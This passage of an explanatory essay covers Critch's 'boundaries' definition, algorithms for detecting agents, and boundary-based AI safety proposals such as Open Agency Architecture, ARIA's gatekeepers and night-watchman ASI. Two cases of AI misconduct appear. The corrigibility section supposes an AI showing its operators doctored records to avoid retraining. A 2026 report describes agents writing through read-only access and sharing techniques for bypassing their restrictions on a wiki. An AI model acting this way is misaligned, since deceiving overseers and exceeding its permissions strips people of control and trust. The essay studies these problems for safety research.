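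The method doesn't locate an agent's boundary, either. It starts from variables that a researcher has chosen, and leaving one out can change which of the others count as decisions or goals. But its basic experiment can be applied to boundaries: a researcher holds V, A and P fixed, varies E, and checks whether V′ or A′ changes. This would detect the implant. The experiment is easy to run in software but often impossible or unethical to run on people.

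### Finding boundaries in data

When experiments are impossible, one can still try to find boundaries from observation. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) do this for boundaries that move. They work in Friston's tradition but argue that having a Markov blanket isn't enough to make something an object, because every element of a system has one at every moment. They therefore use Occam's razor to choose the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behavior.

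Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each small element of a system, at each moment, as interior, boundary or environment. Labels can change, but not directly between interior and environment. A few hidden variables summarise each group, and the interior's variables have no direct link to the environment's. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the hidden variables, then adjusts the rules that connect them. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

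A burning fuse shows why the labels have to move. Each point on the fuse starts as environment, becomes boundary as the flame arrives, then flame, then boundary and environment again. After training on 200 simulated fuses, the algorithm usually labelled them this way, and when a flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse.

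The results were less clear for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method with fixed blankets always picked out the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its second most common labelling treated the still balls as a boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both labellings are sensible, but two parties who had to respect the toy's boundary could easily disagree about where it was.

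Beck and Ramstead also tested their algorithm on a simulated cell made of particles that attract and repel one another. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five: an early disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew structures like flagella, the algorithm labelled it a different object. Such labels may summarise the cell's behaviour well, but they are a poor guide to whether the same living thing has survived. The algorithm also assumes that the hidden variables follow linear rules, and Beck and Ramstead warn that it can't be relied on for prediction. Critch's fourth condition requires a rule that keeps predicting the system well, so their method could at best suggest candidates to test against his definition.

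In December 2025 Gunnar Zarncke published Unsupervised Agent Discovery, a program that looks for agents in unlabelled recordings. It discards variables that hardly change, groups the rest into clusters that share a lot of information, and tests whether each cluster has a blanket. In Critch's letters, the test is whether

p(V′, E′ | V, A, P) = p(V′ | V, A, P) × p(E′ | V, A, P)

up to a small tolerance. If the clusters fail, the program tries again with fewer of them. Once they pass, it sorts each cluster's variables into perceptions, actions and interior.

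Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents, which were simple controllers in a shared environment. When agents interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one, partly because it is designed to try larger clusters when it fails. Critch's formulas don't require this merger, because agents can trade through their perceptions and actions. But the program handles interacting agents poorly, and those are the cases Critch cares about most.

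The program also treats identical agents as one. Solar panels that are far apart but respond to the sun in the same way form a single cluster, which passes the blanket test. *Discovering Agents* has a similar weakness. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, its procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent.

Variables that seldom change caused further errors, and Zarncke rewrote the simulated agents to avoid them. A hidden common cause could also put a boundary in the wrong place. Zarncke says that the program can't yet find agents in real-world data, and that experiments like DeepMind's would help establish the causal structure.

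Other writers have begun to build on the division between agent and world. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, a short post from March 2026, cites Critch's definition and later work by Demski for the mathematics of this division. It defines an agent's goals as events that the agent considers likely, but only if she acts to bring them about. For example, being in Rome tomorrow is a goal for somebody who expects to get there by catching a train. Applying this definition requires first knowing which actions are the agent's, and a program that treated the traveller and the ticket seller as one agent would identify those actions incorrectly.

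## Respect for boundaries as a safety rule for AI, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, two months after defining boundaries, Critch used them to redescribe six sets of AI alignment problems in Part 3b of his sequence. In keeping with his view that boundaries come before preferences, he avoided writing that people prefer to have their boundaries respected. Most of the six treatments are sketches, though three are detailed enough to test against his definition.

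### Correction, scope and twins

A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. In Critch's terms, an incorrigible system defends the boundary around its own processing too well for people to get through. A solution to corrigibility would therefore prescribe how and when the system opens that boundary. The system must also respect the boundary around people's thinking about whether to correct it. An AI violates this second boundary if it lets its operators retrain it but first shows them doctored records so that they won't want to.

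The October definition can represent such a system. Corrections arrive in P, the system's perceptions, and its decision rule is to install any change that an authorised operator sends. The rule never changes, so a correction is no more a violation than reading a persuasive book is. The difficulty is defining "authorised", since changes sent by someone who has stolen an operator's password also arrive through P.

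In Critch's second example, you let an electrician into your home to fix a thermostat, and the electrician may affect your home only through the repairs you agreed to. Sneaking back to unplug a heater is out of bounds, even if it would prevent an electrical fault. So is rigging the thermostat to email your mother from your account, although that is a kind of electrical work. If the electrician overhears your phone call and jokes about the television show you're discussing, that also crosses a boundary, but you can laugh it off. Critch's boundaries are approximate partly because of cases like this.

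Critch calls an agent that works this way a scoped consequentialist. It has a goal and a scope, and the scope can limit what the agent thinks about as well as what it does. He thinks it is a mistake to combine the goal and scope into a single score. One reason is that an agent that loses three points for sending an unwanted email will still send it whenever that gains it four.

In September 2026, Clark described in *Import AI 472* how OpenAI agents had overstepped their scope on a web-lookup task. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write through their read access and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared techniques for bypassing their restrictions. In Critch's terms, they turned a passive channel into an active one.

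The third case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two exact copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Critch argues that no Markov blanket makes one twin independent of her environment, because the environment contains the other twin, who acts as she does. For this decision, she should treat her twin's interior and actions as part of the same organism as herself, and so cooperate. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion with functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure.

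Critch's measures don't support the merger. Suppose both twins run the same program, and you think it equally likely that it cooperates or defects. Before they act, you can't learn which from their boundaries, but looking inside one twin gives you one bit of information about the inside of the other. An ordinary Markov blanket fails here, as Critch says. But infiltration measures what the environment adds once you know a twin's interior, and her interior determines her next move. Infiltration is therefore zero, as is exfiltration, so the October definition treats the twins as perfectly separate. It needs an extra rule for copies before it can do what Critch wants in decision theory.

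### The Open Agency Architecture

davidad gave boundaries a much larger job. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, outlined an AI system that could end what he calls the acute risk period without itself causing a catastrophe. The plan separates learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. His precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that plans against a model it has learned.

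AI services would first help people write a formal model of the world, which people would review piece by piece, much as programmers review code. Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the model is a set of probability distributions, and a plan has to be safe under every distribution in the set. Suppose a plan's chance of disaster is 0.1%, 0.4% and 2% under three of them. If the limit is 1%, the plan fails, however likely the first two distributions seem.

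Other AI services would help people express what they want in the model's language. Some services would look for loopholes by searching for futures that meet every stated requirement but that people would strongly dislike. A training process would then propose policies, and a checker would try to prove that each one meets the requirements. AI could make the checker faster but couldn't affect whether its answers were correct. Finally, stakeholders would bargain over the policies and decide whether to deploy one, perhaps for a few decades.

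Boundaries help define the safety requirements. davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" holds that people can find a set of measurable features, which they understand, such that keeping all of them near zero is feasible and makes existential safety very likely. He was optimistic about this largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's progress on boundaries. Chris Lakin, who organised much of the later work on the subject, reasons in *Safety first* that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes don't happen, which he hopes is easier to arrange than full alignment.

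davidad defended writing the requirements formally, even though people don't carry a formal account of what they want, because informal judgments are inconsistent and because laws, which are increasingly formal bright lines, seem to have helped reduce bad things in the past. A commenter who restated part of the plan objected that anything capable of finding a suitable policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, because it may find whatever was left out of the model. davidad hopes that at least one distribution in the set will reveal when a policy exploits such a gap.

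*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) quotes an April 2023 explanation of the plan that shows how narrow the rule would be. The rule could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, since knives and viruses come from outside the Markov blanket, but probably not from dying of cancer, which develops inside it, where the AI is not supposed to act.

The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Tobacco smoke comes from outside the body and causes cancer. Cells also have membranes, so a tumour that invades healthy tissue violates boundaries at the cellular level. davidad wanted to protect boundaries at various levels of the world model, but someone has to choose the levels. Stopping violence also requires more of an AI than not committing it. During an initial period, while the AI built planetary-scale infrastructure, davidad would have scored only the effects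 of the AI's own actions.

### The surgeon

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue between Lakin and davidad, davidad explained why protecting boundaries isn't enough. He gave the example of a surgeon who has to cut through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. An AI that guarded boundaries too strictly would block the incision, and the patient would have no way to stop it. He wanted "boundary protocols", which would specify how someone can consent to having a boundary crossed.

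Critch had already dealt with this informally, since a crossing that goes through the patient's own decision rule is not a violation. Consent is harder to express mathematically. The patient is unconscious during the operation, so consent given on Monday must permit a crossing on Tuesday. It must cover only one surgeon and one tumour, and it must lapse if the patient changes their mind before the operation. Infiltration and exfiltration compare one time step with the next and have no term for the timing, scope or withdrawal of consent. davidad thought that protocols would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if they worked, but he couldn't see how to fill in the details and hoped Critch would.

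In the dialogue, davidad also hoped to formalise rules, borrowed from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. For the last rule, boundaries would be used to identify the humans in a world model. They would then count as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI could predict them so well that it would otherwise treat them as background characters. davidad said he hadn't thought much about this part.

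### Two workshops in 2024

*Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (2023), which Lakin posted under the forum name Chipmonk, invited people who knew about active inference, embedded agency or the channels that connect living cells. According to Lakin, thirteen people met on 10–12 February 2024, including Critch, davidad, Garrabrant, Demski and Jeff Beck. They aimed to work out what one might want to do with boundaries.

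The second workshop, in Berkeley that April, brought in more mathematicians to agree on a concrete model, though davidad couldn't attend. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) reports that after Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, a small group listed his key words and symbols and discovered that each member had been translating the talk into a different mathematical language. The group ended up negotiating over "system" and "dynamics" instead of "boundary" and "boundary violation", the terms they had come to argue about.

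They proposed defining the basic terms with category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine. An interface is a type of connection, a system is something with an interface, and an interaction is a rule for combining several interfaces into one. Systems combined by such a rule form a new system. They postponed defining "state space", "time" and "part of the system", all of which Critch's definition depends on.

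Other participants wrote about nondeterminism and about a generalised "law of requisite variety", a principle of control theory. Evan Miyazono, one of the organisers, came away with a distinction that may be more useful for safety, between membranes, which separate an agent's body from its surroundings, and the ranges of conditions in which the agent can stay alive. Miyazono suggested calling these ranges margins or viability regimes. For example, someone locked in a sauna can leave the viable range and die while their membrane stays intact.

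Miyazono also posed a problem that davidad's plan would have to solve. If scientists build a world model from many separate theories, they should be able to identify a boundary violation specified in one theory as the same violation in another. For example, an epidemiologist's model may represent an infection as one person moving between two categories, while a cell biologist's model represents it as a virus entering a cell. Miyazono warned that pursuing this problem could lead far from Critch's formulation.

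### From boundaries to cybersecurity

By then davidad was running Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. He now describes his 2022 plan as largely outdated by the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The thesis keeps the formal world model and adds a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted process that lets an autonomous system operate only if a proof shows that it meets its safety specification. Its sample specification is about harm:

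P( for some person v, v is harmed if the AI acts and v is not harmed if it does nothing ) < 1/10,000

Both halves use the same unknowns. The AI isn't to blame if a storm would have cut off a hospital's power whoever ran the grid, but it is if the hospital would have kept its power without the AI. The AI can't offset one injury by preventing ten others, and it doesn't breach the rule by failing to help. In both respects the formula resembles a rule against crossing boundaries. But the thesis leaves each application to define "harmed" and doesn't use Critch's boundaries. The proposed applications included electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can directly list the harms they fear, so the engineers probably had little need for a general theory.

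The programme then moved further away. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), davidad explained that he had dropped a planned machine-learning effort because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and turned to making society more resilient. The programme would build tools that let AI agents prove that software and other systems are correct, beginning with cybersecurity.

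The new thesis still includes the comparison with doing nothing, but it no longer includes a general rule about people's boundaries. By October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. davidad's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall. A firewall is one of Critch's examples of a boundary, but its engineers already know where it is, so they don't have to find it by measuring information.

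### Night watchmen

Boundaries also had a place in a more drastic proposal. In August 2022 davidad suggested on Twitter that, once the acute risk period was over, a single dominant AI should guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing else. He called it a night watchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a state that only protects people's rights. Its utility function was roughly

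U = minᵢ min( −bᵢ, −sᵢ )

where bᵢ is how badly others have violated citizen i's boundaries and sᵢ is how far i falls short of a baseline of natural resources. The watchman cares only about whoever is worst off, so it wouldn't sacrifice one person to spare a crowd some lesser injury. But if one citizen has already suffered a violation of size 10 that nobody can undo, inflicting a 9 on everyone else leaves U unchanged. davidad offered this in a tweet, and a serious version would need to fix it.

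Eric Neyman (2025) independently arrived at a similar idea in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. His artificial superintelligence (ASI) would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of dangerous rivals to itself, but leave individual murders to national governments. A treaty between the major powers would set its rules, and might even include an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Neyman doesn't use Critch's definition, and he hardly needs it for borders between states.

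Neyman's watchman would also prevent extortion in negotiations, which brings back the problem Critch started from. A commenter observed that if nobody can go to war, a great deal depends on what happens when talks fail. On Earth, the parties could fall back on existing property rights, but those would not settle who gets unclaimed resources in space.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the solar system, because a distant government could not punish violations in time. Its universal code would require respect for property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Clark notes that the guards might lock in a bad set of rules, and that identical guards could all fail in the same way. The code also relies on ownership, which cannot be determined by measuring what flows across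 an object's surface.

### Harm without crossing, and other moral objections

Roman Leventov, commenting on Lakin's compilation, imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops. People die because they can't support themselves, though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had agreed to support them, breaking the agreement would be theft, but this doesn't cover an AI that never made such an agreement.

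davidad had a better answer available. His 2022 plan already included a minimum of good things, such as resources sufficient for at least a person's previous standard of living, and he agreed with Lakin that boundaries would not be sufficient for safety. The ARIA formula can catch Leventov's AI too, depending on when the comparison starts. If the alternative is an AI that never took over the economy, people would have kept their skills and survived, so the deaths count as harm. If the comparison starts on the day the AI stops, stopping and doing nothing are the same, and the formula registers no harm at all.

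Leventov also argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical. Lakin wondered whether the theory should minimise the total number of boundary violations, but disliked how close that came to utilitarianism and left the question open.

In a comment on the dialogue, Miyazono objected that some boundaries are matters of convention. Property rights and town limits, for example, vary with law and custom. Miyazono saw an advantage in this, because an AI could enforce the boundaries that the law already protects. Doing so would make the system easier to deploy but give up much of the objectivity that Critch valued in boundaries.

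Miyazono's other questions show that the objective definition is difficult to apply even to bodies. Critch's measures could show a child gradually becoming more separate from its mother, but not how much separation a foetus or baby needs to have its own boundary. Parents also feed, wash and vaccinate babies who can't consent. Euthanasia always violates a boundary that protects the body's metabolism, but a person's request may permit it if the boundary protects their decisions. If a patient has dementia, it's unclear whether to follow the wishes they expressed ten years ago or those they express now. Everyone breathes out carbon dioxide that others breathe in, so the rule also needs a threshold for toxins, which Miyazono doubted a single principle could supply.

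In 2023 a philosopher working on deontological AI, meaning AI that follows moral rules instead of adding up consequences, pointed out that rules based on boundaries have a lot in common with libertarian deontology, which philosophers have debated at least since Nozick's work in the 1970s. davidad acknowledged that the phrase "night watchman" came from this tradition. Rules based on boundaries also share its difficulties. Someone who walks past a drowning child crosses no boundary, and neither does davidad's AI if it leaves a cancer untreated. Nozick also distinguished between never violating rights oneself and minimising violations by everyone, and Lakin faced the same choice over Hitler.

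The same philosopher recommended the literature on republicanism, a political tradition that distinguishes interference from domination. A slave whose master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. A night watchman could respect every boundary on Earth and still have this kind of power over everyone. Forethought wants its guards to be unchallengeable. Neyman would let the major powers amend or retire his night watchman by consensus, which gives them some protection but leaves everyone else dependent on them.
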